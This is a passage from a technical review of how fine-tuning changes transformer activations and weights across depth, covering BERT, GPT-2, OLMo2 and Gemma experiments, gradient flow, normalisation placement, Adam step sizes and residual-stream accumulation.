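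Billa tested whether objectives less like pretraining produce steeper profiles. Before any fine-tuning, Billa ran the same text through the model once for each objective and recorded how that objective would push the activations at the last layer. Billa measured an objective's distance from pretraining by how much its push differed from that of the pretraining objective. Greater distances tended to go with steeper profiles in eight of the nine models, and in all nine when distance was measured a second way.

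If distance and slope were unrelated, agreement in at least eight of nine models would happen by chance about 4% of the time. This evidence is suggestive, but each model had only four or five objectives to compare, and the nine results are not fully independent because the models shared most of these objectives.

BERT's sentence-order task shows that distance from pretraining is not the only factor. The task was moderately far from pretraining by one of Billa's measures, but it had the steepest slope of any objective in BERT-base, at 1.09. The original model predicted that the second sentence followed the first for 88% of inputs, although this was true for only half of them. Most of its errors were therefore of the same kind, and training pushed the activations consistently in one direction to correct them.

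Size made less difference than the objective. For next-word prediction, the slope was between 0.18 and 0.22 in OPT models from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and between 0.13 and 0.17 in Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion. Billa used LoRA for the models above 2 billion parameters because of limited memory, so the models differed in training method as well as size. But the pattern persisted in models with billions of parameters.

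### Instruction-tuned models up to 32 billion parameters

All the transformers in Billa's study date from 2018 to 2023, and none of the runs taught a model to follow instructions. Zhao and colleagues studied instruction tuning in Mistral-7B and in four OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose these models because the developers had released both a base version and a version with SFT alone. Most of the other families they considered lacked such a version or had also gone through preference training or reinforcement learning, so they could not have attributed the changes to SFT.

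They compared the released versions on text from seven benchmarks on subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Similarity between the versions fell gradually with depth, then sharply near the output. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the sharp drop in CKA began at layer 56 of 64, and the average activation shifted most in the final five layers.

Zhao and colleagues describe the middle layers as stable. But CKA responds weakly to small changes, so the high scores show only that these layers changed less than the last ones, not that they were unchanged by SFT.

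The last layers were already unusual in the base model. Zhao and colleagues calculated effective rank, which estimates how many directions contribute substantially to the activations. It fell to less than a fifth of its level in earlier layers in roughly the last fifth of the network, while the largest components of the activations grew. The curve was almost the same in the base and fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning changed individual activations in these layers without altering the general pattern. Because of this pattern, a few large directions dominate CKA near the output, and changes in those directions alone could produce much of its final drop.

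This may be one reason the size of the drop varies so much between models. CKA fell by about 0.06 at the last layer of OLMo2-32B after it was trained to follow instructions, and by about 0.60 in GPT-2 medium after further training on next-word prediction in Billa's experiments. GPT-2 probably didn't learn ten times as much. Differences in the models' activations, the test inputs and the final normalisation all affect the score, so CKA is more useful for comparing layers within a model than for comparing models.

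Zhao and colleagues also measured weight change in models they fine-tuned themselves on a separate dataset. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, the attention weights moved by about 0.05 in the early layers. The change rose steadily after the midpoint and passed 0.10 in the last layer, about twice the early amount. This increase is much more gradual than the sudden drop in CKA might suggest.

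Layers with larger weight changes also tended to have lower cosine similarity between the base and fine-tuned models, with a correlation of −0.79 in the 13-billion-parameter model. This does not show that the weight changes in a layer caused its activations to diverge, because any two kinds of change that increase with depth will be correlated across layers, and some of the change in late activations comes from earlier layers.

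### Most activation change comes early in training

The studies described so far mostly compare a model before and after training. Chopra also measured changes during training. Chopra started with a version of Gemma 3 1B that Google had already trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuned separate copies on natural language inference, school mathematics problems and the refusal of harmful requests, using 2,000 examples for each. After every 400 examples, Chopra compared the current model with the original on 100 examples kept out of training. Chopra also trained a fourth copy to call software tools, using only 50 examples for training and 13 for testing.

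The table gives the cosine similarity between the original and current models for their activations ("raw") and for the SAE features of those activations. Each layer's SAE had a dictionary of 262,144 features.

| Task | Training examples | Raw, layer 7 | Raw, layer 13 | Raw, layer 22 | SAE, layer 7 | SAE, layer 13 | SAE, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 400 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.971 | 0.909 | 0.924 | 0.740 |
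| Inference | 1,200 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.963 | 0.893 | 0.872 | 0.637 |
| Inference | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 400 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.975 | 0.927 | 0.934 | 0.793 |
| Mathematics | 1,200 | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.970 | 0.907 | 0.916 | 0.753 |
| Mathematics | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 400 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.932 | 0.914 | 0.762 |
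| Refusal | 1,200 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.907 | 0.890 | 0.725 |
| Refusal | 2,000 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 50 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

Layer 22 had changed more than the other two layers by the first checkpoint, on every task and by both measures. Late layers therefore started changing before early layers had finished. The order of layers 7 and 13 is less consistent. Raw activations changed more at layer 13, but SAE features sometimes changed more at layer 7. Each layer has its own SAE, so small differences between layers may come from the SAEs. The same applies to refusal training, where all the similarity scores showed the most change at layer 22 but Chopra's count of features that switched on or off showed the most at layer 7.

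Most of the raw change happened early in training. At layer 22, the first 400 examples produced 73% of the final change for inference, 78% for mathematics and 80% for refusal, measured as the fall in cosine similarity from 1. At a constant pace, they would have produced 20%. Tool calling changed layer 22 about as much in 50 examples as mathematics did in 400.

SAE features changed over a longer period than raw activations, but only on some tasks. For inference, 59% of the final change in layer 22 features had happened by the first checkpoint. Similarity then fell by another 0.035 to 0.062 with every further 400 examples, with no sign of levelling off by the end. For mathematics, 71% of the change in features had happened by the first checkpoint. For refusal, the figure was 81%, so the features settled at about the same pace as the raw activations.

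It is unclear what the model was learning during the first 400 examples. It could already follow instructions, so some of the early change may have been adjustment to the new examples' format. The slower change in features for inference may mean that the model was still refining how it did the task. Comparing the checkpoints with the model's accuracy would help to distinguish between these explanations.

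### A closer look at the first steps

Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues followed the start of training more closely in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026). They used LoRA to fine-tune four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on helpful answers, harmless answers or a mixture of both. Early in training, they saved a copy of each model every five steps, with 32 examples in each step.

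Persistent homology describes the shape of a set of points. Here each point was the activation for one prompt. The method joins every pair of points closer than some distance, then gradually increases that distance. As it does, separate groups of points merge, and rings of points form loops that later fill in. The method records the distances at which each group and loop appears and disappears. Malhotra and colleagues measured how much the record of loops changed between one saved copy and the next.

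The change was fastest near the start of training and then slowed. In Gemma 3 1B, the rate peaked after 15 to 20 steps, or about 480 to 640 examples. In Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, it peaked after 5 to 10 steps, or 160 to 320 examples. A test of whether this pattern was real compared the actual order of the saved copies with many shuffled orders. The actual order had significantly more change in the first third of training in 11 of 12 combinations of model and training data.

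These results fit Chopra's, although the models, data and training methods differed. Both studies also found that coarse measures can settle while finer ones continue to change. In Gemma, the average position and spread of the activations settled by about step 35, while the loops continued to change. The evidence from loops is weaker, however. A random cloud of points of the same size contained about 238 loops, so some of the continuing change could be noise.

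The internal changes did not always lead to an obvious change in behaviour. The three models that started without instruction tuning refused only 2% to 3% of harmful prompts throughout training, even when they trained on harmless answers. A more sensitive comparison showed that their output probabilities did change. Counting refusals would therefore have missed changes that were visible in the activations. In the nine combinations of model and data with detailed timings, the internal change peaked either at the same saved copy as the change in output probabilities or one copy earlier, which gives a monitor almost no advance warning.

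The main results come from a single late layer in each model. That layer changed early in training, but these results cannot show whether early layers settled before or after the late ones.

### Reinforcement learning and other untested cases

The early burst of change may be specific to SFT. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two Qwen models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, by both SFT and reinforcement learning, using the same base model and dataset for both methods. They compared the results by training a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but learns one dictionary of features for several models at once. It can therefore identify which features the models share and which belong mainly to one of them.

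Most features remained common to the base and fine-tuned models under both SFT and reinforcement learning. SFT quickly added many specialised features, which then stabilised. Reinforcement learning made smaller changes that continued to develop during training. Checking a model only near the start of training could therefore miss more with reinforcement learning than with SFT.

Two differences between the studies may explain why Shi and colleagues' result for SFT differs from the continuing change that Chopra saw on the inference task. Chopra measured how strongly the model used features from the original dictionary, while Shi and colleagues looked for features specific to the new model. Chopra's training runs were also short, so all 2,000 examples might count as "early" in a longer run.

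These differences in timing do not show whether reinforcement learning has the same depth profile as SFT. Billa's experiments did not include reinforcement learning, and Zhao and colleagues excluded both it and preference training. Malhotra and colleagues used a dataset of human preferences, but they trained their models by SFT on the preferred answers alone. Zhao and colleagues also excluded mixture-of-experts models. In these models, each token passes through only a few of the many feed-forward networks in a layer, so the change measured at a layer could depend heavily on which networks the test inputs use.

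## Larger updates near the output as an explanation

The simplest explanation for delayed specialisation is that late layers are closest to the loss. Backpropagation starts at the output, and if its signal weakens on the way back, early layers receive smaller gradients, take smaller steps and stay closer to their initial weights. Zhao and colleagues made a version of this their central hypothesis, and they found larger weight changes in the top layers, which is consistent with it. They did not test what happens when every layer takes steps of the same size. Billa did, and found that change still increased with depth in some models but not in others.

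The argument assumes that gradients shrink towards the input and that smaller gradients lead to smaller steps. Both assumptions often fail in transformers.

### How a gradient travels back through the layers

Let $g_l$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream after layer $l$. It describes how the loss would respond to a small change in each number in the stream. If every layer replaced its input instead of adding to it, the chain rule would give

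$$g_{l-1} = J_l^\top g_l,$$

where $J_l$, the layer's Jacobian, records how much each number in the layer's output changes when each number in its input changes. The gradient at an early layer would then be a product of many Jacobians. Suppose the stream is a single number and each layer's output changes by a tenth as much as its input. In a 12-layer network, the gradient at layer 1 would be $0.1^{11}$ times the gradient at layer 12, or one hundred-billionth as large. Early layers would hardly learn at all.

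A transformer layer adds its output to the stream, which changes the formula to

$$g_{l-1} = (I + J_l)^\top g_l = g_l + J_l^\top g_l.$$

The first term passes the gradient back unchanged, however small the layer's own Jacobian is. In the same example, each layer now multiplies the gradient by 1.1, so the gradient at layer 1 is 2.9 times as large as at layer 12. If each layer's output moved in the opposite direction to its input, the factor would be 0.9, and the gradient at layer 1 would be 0.31 times as large as at layer 12. Being further from the loss therefore does not by itself give early layers smaller gradients.

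The gradient for a layer's weights also depends on the layer's activations. When a matrix multiplies a vector $x$, the norm of the matrix's gradient for that token is the norm of $x$ times the norm of the gradient at the matrix's output. So two layers can receive equally large gradients from the residual stream and still have very different weight gradients.

### Normalisation before or after the addition

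Transformers also contain normalisation steps, which rescale vectors to a standard size. The original transformer and BERT normalise the stream after each addition, an arrangement called post-norm. In the pre-norm arrangement, the model normalises only the input to the attention or feed-forward part. If $N$ is the normalisation, the two designs are

$$\text{post-norm: } h_l = N\big(h_{l-1} + f_l(h_{l-1})\big), \qquad \text{pre-norm: } h_l = h_{l-1} + f_l\big(N(h_{l-1})\big).$$

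Pre-norm is now the default in large language models, according to Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*.

In a post-norm model, the gradient has to pass through $N$ at every addition. Li, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Mix-LN*, showed that each pass multiplies the gradient by roughly $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the numbers being normalised. Chen and Wei estimate that $\sigma$ is about $\sqrt{2}$ at the start of training, because the stream and the layer's output are about the same size. The direct path then multiplies the gradient by about 0.71 at each addition. A 12-layer model has 24 additions, one for each attention and feed-forward part, so the gradient on that path would fall to 1/4,096 of its original size. In a pre-norm model, the direct path bypasses $N$. *B2T Connection* (2022) explains that the gradient from upper layers therefore survives even if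 normalisation greatly weakens the rest of the signal.

*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) measured gradients in small translation models before training. The gradients grew towards the output with post-norm, as the simple explanation requires, but were almost the same size at every layer with pre-norm.

Other measurements of pre-norm models contradict the simple explanation. *NormFormer* (2021) reports significantly larger gradients in early layers than in late ones. Li, Yin and Liu trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalised. At the start of training, gradients shrank towards the output in the pre-norm model and towards the input in the post-norm model. They attribute the pre-norm result to the residual stream growing as each layer adds to it. Later layers therefore divide their input by a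 larger number, which makes their Jacobians small compared with the identity term.

However, the position of normalisation does not fully determine whether gradients are larger in late layers. *Taming LLMs by Scaling Learning Rates with Gradient Grouping* (2025) found larger gradients in the late layers of a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model during pretraining, although LLaMA models use pre-norm. In *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that gradients in 18-layer translation models vanished only in post-norm decoders, not in post-norm encoders. The vanishing occurred mostly where the decoder reads the encoder's output, and BERT has no such component. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions about a network at the start of training, that gradients do not shrink on their way back through a post-norm encoder.

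Being next to the loss does seem to matter for the output head, the matrix that turns the final vectors into a score for each token. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found that the head accounted for most of the total gradient norm during the training of small language models. But the head is not one of the layers in a depth profile, so its large gradient does not establish that gradients decline gradually through the rest of the network.

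These studies measured gradients during training from scratch, and a pretrained network could behave differently. Still, their results make it hard to explain delayed specialisation by gradient size alone, because BERT, which uses post-norm, and GPT-2, which uses pre-norm, both had positive slopes in all of Billa's ordinary runs.

### Gradients during fine-tuning

Gradients also vary greatly between layers during fine-tuning, but not always because of distance from the loss. In *Aletheia*, Saket (2026) measured the gradients of 14 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on five batches of instruction-following data before training them. In most of the models, the half of the layers with the largest gradients accounted for more than 80% of the total. Saket does not say where those layers were, so they may not have been the ones nearest the output.

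The same network can have different gradient profiles on different tasks. *From Parameters to Performance* (2025) reports that gradients in the late layers of Qwen-2-0.5B stayed relatively high on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, but were much lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The late layers were equally close to the loss in both cases, so the data must have made the difference.

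In *NormTune*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) found one way the data can have this effect. They used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on worked solutions to difficult problems, and split the loss between words and markers that organise the reasoning, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and all other tokens. The gradients from the two parts conflicted and partly cancelled out in early layers, but were more compatible in late layers. Early layers can therefore receive a weak overall gradient even when each part of the loss produces a strong one.

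In both full fine-tuning and LoRA, the total weight change in the layer that changed most was about six times that in the layer that changed least. LoRA changed the weights much less overall, especially in early layers. When Li, Hu and colleagues raised the learning rate for the layers that had changed least, average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks improved by 24% for a small LoRA. This suggests that those layers had been updated too little. But the method never sets a layer's learning rate below its original value, so some of the improvement may have come from faster training overall.

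An older experiment shows that how far a layer moves also depends on what other layers have already learned. In *Improving Stability of Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models via Component-Wise Gradient Norm Clipping*, Yang and Ma (2022) fine-tuned BERT-large on a small inference dataset, training the top of the network first and unfreezing the next layer down whenever the model stopped improving. The newly unfrozen layers hardly moved, and accuracy was much worse than with full fine-tuning. Accuracy improved when they reset the upper layers to their pretrained weights before each new stage. Yang and Ma concluded that the upper layers had settled into a solution that left the lower layers little to contribute. A weaker form of this could occur in ordinary fine-tuning if late layers learn faster, but their experiment did not test that.

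### Adam and the size of a step

Even when early gradients are smaller, the optimiser may not take smaller steps. In plain gradient descent, a gradient 1,000 times smaller produces a step 1,000 times smaller. Most transformer training uses Adam or a close relative, which keeps two running averages for every weight:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2.$$

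Here $g_t$ is the weight's gradient at step $t$, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how quickly the averages forget old values. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, Adam then changes the weight by

$$\Delta w_t = -\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient becomes 1,000 times smaller, the top and bottom of the fraction shrink together and the step stays almost the same. A weight with a steady gradient of 1 and a weight with a steady gradient of 0.001 both move by about $\eta$ per step.

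Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of the attention weights in an 18-layer pre-norm encoder differed greatly in size, but the weights moved by similar amounts from one pass through the data to the next.

Layers can move by different amounts under Adam because consistent gradients produce larger steps than inconsistent ones. If a weight's gradient alternates between 1 and −1, $m_t$ stays near zero while $v_t$ stays near 1, so the weight barely moves. Steps in a consistent direction also take a layer further. After 1,000 steps of equal length, a layer is 1,000 step lengths from its starting point if every step went in the same direction, but typically only about 32 if the directions were random. The larger weight changes that Zhao and colleagues found near the output could therefore come from steadier gradients rather than larger ones.

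The size of the starting weights also matters, because a step of a given length is a larger proportional change in a layer whose weights are small. Given these differences, late layers might take larger steps, and this needs to be tested directly.

### The equal-step control

Billa's control makes every layer take a step of the same relative size. It works as follows:

1. Save a copy of the weights.
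2. Let AdamW, a common version of Adam, take its usual step.
3. For each layer, compare the length of that step with the norm of the saved weights.
4. Lengthen or shorten the step until it is 0.001 times the norm of the weights, without changing its direction.

If $W_l$ is all the weights in layer $l$ and $\Delta W_l$ is the step that AdamW took, the layer's new weights are

$$W_l + 0.001\,\frac{\|W_l\|}{\|\Delta W_l\|}\,\Delta W_l.$$

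For example, suppose layer 2 has a weight norm of 40 and AdamW's step has length 0.01, while layer 11 has a weight norm of 50 and a step of length 0.2. The control sets the step lengths to 0.04 and 0.05, which makes layer 2's step four times as long and layer 11's a quarter as long. The embeddings and other parameters outside the layers form a separate group that follows the same rule.

Billa applied the control throughout fine-tuning and then measured the depth profile as usual. If larger steps near the output were the whole cause, the slope should vanish.

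The table gives the slope of Procrustes distance against relative depth for continued pretraining ("language modelling") and the two contrastive objectives, SimCSE and Barlow Twins.

| Model | Block design | Language modelling, ordinary | Language modelling, equal-step | SimCSE, ordinary | SimCSE, equal-step | Barlow Twins, ordinary | Barlow Twins, equal-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.265 | 0.238 | 0.546 | 0.668 | 0.639 | 0.666 |
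| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 | 0.332 | −0.233 | 0.304 | 0.348 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 | 0.849 | −0.006 | 0.648 | 0.384 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 | 0.418 | −0.106 | 0.283 | −0.236 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 | 0.397 | −0.146 | 0.278 | −0.159 |

For language modelling, BERT kept most of its slope, the slopes of OPT and GPT-2 became steeper, CodeGen's fell by about 40%, and Pythia's dropped to zero. Training the models to fill in missing stretches of text gave a similar pattern, with equal-step slopes of 0.239 in BERT, 0.385 in OPT, 0.595 in GPT-2, 0.162 in CodeGen and 0.018 in Pythia. The contrastive objectives often reversed the slope in models that predict the next word, but not in BERT.

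The ordinary runs in the table used lower learning rates near the input, and the control overrides these rates. For language modelling, slopes calculated from Billa's profiles for runs with a uniform learning rate are similar to those in the table, ranging from 0.126 in Pythia to 0.523 in GPT-2. The choice of learning rates matters more for CodeGen trained with SimCSE, where the slope is 0.397 in the table but 0.154 with a uniform rate.

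### The profiles behind the slopes

Pythia's layers changed by different amounts, even though its slope was zero. In the equal-step run for language modelling, the Procrustes distance rose from 0.373 at the shallowest depth to 0.956 at a relative depth of 0.40, then fell to 0.479 at the deepest. A straight line fitted to these distances is flat because the rise and fall offset each other. The control therefore moved the largest change to the middle of the network.

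GPT-2's steep slope comes mostly from the last depth. The distance rose only from 0.254 to 0.308 over the first six depths, then jumped to 1.07 at the last. Without the last depth, the slope falls from 0.605 to 0.108, about the same as in the run with a uniform learning rate. The final normalisation may contribute to that jump, so GPT-2 is weaker evidence than its slope suggests. Without the last depth, OPT's slope is still 0.223 and BERT's is still 0.204.

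The slope also does not show how much the control changed the early layers. When BERT was trained to predict missing words with a uniform learning rate, its last depth changed 3.9 times as much as its first. With equal steps, the ratio was 1.8. The ratio fell from about 40 to 4.1 in OPT and from 8.0 to 4.2 in GPT-2, although the slope increased in both models. In Pythia and CodeGen, it fell to about 1.3. Early layers changed much more when the control gave them larger steps, and the relative gap between early and late layers shrank. Unequal updates therefore probably explain a substantial part of delayed specialisation, even where the slope remained.

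Some of this reduction may come from the equal-step runs changing the models more overall. Billa chose the step size of 0.001 to produce about as much change as ordinary training. But at BERT's shallowest depth, the distance was 0.292 after one pass through the data with equal steps, compared with 0.088 after three passes with a uniform learning rate. A smaller step size would have made the comparison cleaner.

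### Sequential and parallel blocks

Billa's results at first suggest that the design of the layers matters. The feed-forward part $F$ sees the output of the attention part $A$ only in a sequential block:

$$\text{sequential: } u = h + A(h),\quad h' = u + F(u); \qquad \text{parallel: } h' = h + A(h) + F(h).$$

The equal-step slope was positive in 10 of 12 runs with sequential blocks but in only 3 of 8 with parallel blocks, and one of those 3 slopes was close to zero (0.018). Billa suggests that sequential blocks specialise by depth under most objectives, while parallel blocks do so only when the training signal itself differs by depth. Billa describes this mechanism as consistent with the data but not demonstrated.

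The difference did not persist in larger models. Billa ran the control on OPT-1.3B and Pythia-1.4B with next-word prediction.

| Model | Block design | Ordinary slope | Equal-step slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |

At the larger size, the model with parallel blocks had the steeper equal-step slope. The control reduced the larger OPT model's slope by more than half, whereas it had increased the smaller OPT model's slope. Slopes under ordinary training barely changed with size, so this reversal did not appear there.

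Billa matched the number of steps and the effective batch size across the two scales. This matters because the control fixes the length of each step, so the data can affect only its direction, and smaller batches give noisier directions. But each equal-step result comes from a single run. Billa also gives only slopes for the larger models, so Pythia-1.4B's profile could have another hump. To isolate the effect of block design, researchers would need to train models that differ only in that design.

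### Amplified noise and unequal effects

The contrastive results are the hardest to interpret. Billa found that contrastive objectives give early layers almost no gradient in models that predict the next word. The control still makes those layers take full-sized steps, so random variation between batches largely determines the direction of those steps. In OPT trained with SimCSE, the shallowest depth changed by 0.009 in the ordinary run and by 1.19, out of a possible 1.41, in the run with equal steps.

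With equal steps, OPT changed by at least 1.12 at each of the first six depths. Such large early changes left little room for a positive slope, and the slope became negative because the last depth changed less, at 0.786. GPT-2, Pythia and CodeGen also changed by 0.9 or more at nearly every depth under SimCSE. The reversed slope in these runs shows the effect of noise overwriting the early layers, so it does not show that larger late steps caused the pattern in ordinary training.

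Steps of equal relative size can also have unequal effects on what a layer computes. Liu and colleagues analysed how random weight changes affect the output of an untrained network. In a pre-norm model whose layers all produce outputs of similar size, the $i$-th addition to the residual stream contributes to the squared change in the output in proportion to $1/i$. The twelfth addition therefore contributes a twelfth as much as the first, because the stream is larger by then. In a post-norm model, all additions contribute equally. Pretrained networks may not follow this rule, but it shows why equal weight changes are not a neutral baseline. Billa suggests equalising the effect of each step instead, which would take much more computation.

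The control also equalises only the size of each step, not the total distance a layer moves. The larger models took 15,625 steps, each 0.001 times the norm of the layer's weights. A layer would end up about 0.125 times its weight norm from its starting point if the steps pointed in random directions, but could move more than 15 times its weight norm if they all pointed the same way. So late layers could still move much further than early ones if their gradients were more consistent in direction. Comparing each layer's final weights with its original weights would show whether they did.

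Billa ran the control on seven transformers, using only Wikipedia text and no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. It is therefore unknown whether equal steps would remove the late-layer changes that Zhao and colleagues found in instruction-tuned models.

Within those limits, the positive slopes for language modelling in BERT and OPT rule out unequal step size as the whole cause of delayed specialisation, but they do not identify the other causes. Even with equal steps, a slope could come from steadier gradients, change that builds up along the residual stream, or early features that the new task can reuse.

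## Accumulated change and reusable early features as explanations

Each layer adds its output to a residual stream that already holds the outputs of earlier layers. Changes in those outputs accumulate, so late activations could change most even if fine-tuning altered every layer equally. Another possible explanation is that early features already suit the new task and need little change. Both explanations could be true of the same model, but they lead to different predictions about local change, the part of a layer's change that comes from its own new weights.

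### How change builds up

This derivation relies only on the architecture, not on any measurements. Let $h_l$ and $h'_l$ be the stream after layer $l$ in the base and fine-tuned models, and let $f_l$ and $f'_l$ be what the layer computes in each. Both streams are sums of layer outputs, so the difference between them is

$$h'_l - h_l = (h'_0 - h_0) + \sum_{j=1}^{l}\big[f'_j(h'_{j-1}) - f_j(h_{j-1})\big].$$

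Each term in the sum splits exactly into a local and an inherited part:

$$f'_j(h'_{j-1}) - f_j(h_{j-1}) = \underbrace{f'_j(h_{j-1}) - f_j(h_{j-1})}_{\text{local: new weights, same input}} + \underbrace{f'_j(h'_{j-1}) - f'_j(h_{j-1})}_{\text{inherited: changed input}}.$$

For example, in the earlier toy network, layer 1 outputs half of its input and layer 2 outputs a copy, so the stream goes from 2 to 3 and then 6. Suppose this time that fine-tuning changes both layers, so that layer 1 outputs a full copy of its input and layer 2 outputs 1.5 times its input. The stream now goes from 2 to 4 and then 10, and layer 2's output has risen from 3 to 6. If the new layer 2 received the base model's input of 3, it would output 4.5, so 1.5 of the rise is local and the other 1.5 is inherited. The stream after layer 2 has risen by 4, the sum of these two parts and the rise of 1 in layer 1's output.

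*FeatCal* (2026) proves a similar identity for models made by merging several fine-tuned models, and Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, uses another to study a model trained on a series of tasks. In both identities, the change at the output is the sum of every layer's local change after all the later layers have acted on it, and those layers can enlarge, shrink or cancel it. Wu points out that subtracting neighbouring points on a depth profile therefore does not give a layer's own contribution.

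### When relative change grows with depth

Whether accumulation produces a rising profile depends on the directions of the changes. Suppose every layer of the base model adds a vector of size 1 to the residual stream, and fine-tuning changes each of these vectors by a vector of size 0.05. Independent vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, so the size of their sum grows as the square root of their number. If the vectors point the same way, the size of their sum grows in proportion to their number.

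The table assumes that the base model's writes are independent and ignores the initial token vector.

| Layer | Size of base stream | Change, independent | Relative change, independent | Change, aligned | Relative change, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.10 | 5% | 0.20 | 10% |
| 16 | 4 | 0.20 | 5% | 0.80 | 20% |
| 64 | 8 | 0.40 | 5% | 3.20 | 40% |

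If the changes are independent, the absolute change grows but the relative change stays flat, so mean shift, an absolute measure, could rise while cosine similarity, CKA and Procrustes distance show no trend. If the changes are aligned, the relative change grows too.

The assumption about the base stream is a simplification. *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (2020) confirmed the square-root growth in a simple untrained network with normalised layers. In trained language models, however, *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports that the first few and final layers contribute much more to the stream, relative to its size, than those in between. A large contribution from the final layers could raise or lower the relative change, depending on how much of it fine-tuning altered.

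There is some reason to expect aligned changes, because the gradient travels back along the stream largely intact and so gives neighbouring layers similar signals about which way to push the stream. *Fixup Initialization* (2019) argues that, at the start of training, the updates to different layers align instead of cancelling out. *Tensor Programs VI* (2023) describes the layers' initial contributions as independent but the contributions of their updates as highly correlated. Both works analyse networks trained from scratch, so fine-tuned models may behave differently.

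If the changes do align, weight updates of equal size in every layer could still produce a rising profile. A slope that remains under the equal-step control therefore does not show that late layers have specialised.

Accumulation is a less convincing explanation for BERT, which normalises the stream after every addition. If each normalisation divides the stream by about $\sqrt{2}$, as Chen and Wei estimate for the start of training, it also shrinks the changes the stream already carries. Aligned changes of size $e$ would then level off at

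$$\frac{e}{\sqrt{2}-1} \approx 2.4e,$$

and would reach 88% of that limit by layer 3. In Billa's equal-step run on BERT, Procrustes distance rose only from 0.292 to 0.314 over the first three of the seven depths, then climbed to 0.512 at the last. Simple accumulation would put most of the rise at the beginning. A trained BERT may not follow the estimate closely, but the late rise suggests that something else contributed.

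### Change in frozen layers

Frozen layers isolate inherited change, because their weights are fixed and any change in their activations must come from earlier parameters. Wu trained a 48-layer model with a large table that feeds extra vectors for short token sequences into the second layer. In one set of runs, Wu trained only this table. On general programming text, representational change grew from zero at the first layer to about 15% of the original activations' size at the output. Relative change can therefore build up through a network's layers even when their weights stay fixed.

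Billa's runs with the bottom half of the layers frozen offer a similar test. Activations in the frozen layers still changed, apparently because the token embeddings remained trainable. The table gives Procrustes distances for continued pretraining. The first three depths are in the frozen half, and the last column comes from runs that trained all layers at the same learning rate.

| Model | Depth 0.10 | Depth 0.25 | Depth 0.40 | Last depth, bottom half frozen | Last depth, all layers trained |
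|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.058 | 0.082 | 0.090 | 0.323 | 0.344 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.058 | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.198 | 0.270 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.143 | 0.398 | 0.446 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.092 | 0.079 | 0.071 | 0.239 | 0.285 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.091 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.756 | 0.813 |
| OPT-125m | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.255 | 0.285 |

Inherited change grew through the frozen layers of BERT and RoBERTa, stayed level in CodeGen, and shrank in Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT. It can shrink in relative terms when later layers add large outputs that are nearly the same in the base and fine-tuned models. This may also have happened in the equal-step run on Pythia-160m, where change peaked in the middle layers and then fell.

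Freezing the bottom half of the layers reduced the change at the last depth by only 6% to 27%, so most of the late change did not require updates to the lower layers' weights. These results make it unlikely that the change in late layers comes mainly from early ones. However, the upper layers may have changed more to compensate for the frozen ones, and change could still have accumulated within the upper half.

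### Measuring local change directly

To separate the two kinds of change, researchers can run the base model on test inputs and save the stream entering each layer for every token. They then feed each saved stream to the corresponding fine-tuned layer and subtract the base layer's output from the fine-tuned layer's. The difference is the layer's local change, and the rest of the change in its output is inherited.

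If total change rises with depth while local change is equal at every layer, accumulation explains the profile. If local change also rises, the late layers themselves have changed more. The published profiles from Billa, Merchant and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues combine local and accumulated change. Wu gives a decomposition into the two, but notes that the recorded activations did not include the extra pass needed to separate them.

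The split between inherited and local change also depends on which model's input the layers receive. In the toy network, the base model's layer 2 would output 4 if it received the fine-tuned model's input of 4. Measured this way, the inherited part is 1 and the local part is 2, instead of 1.5 each. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025) take this approach in *TuCo*. They run the fine-tuned model and, at each layer, compute what the base layer would have output for the same stream. The difference between the two outputs is the layer's "fine-tuning component".

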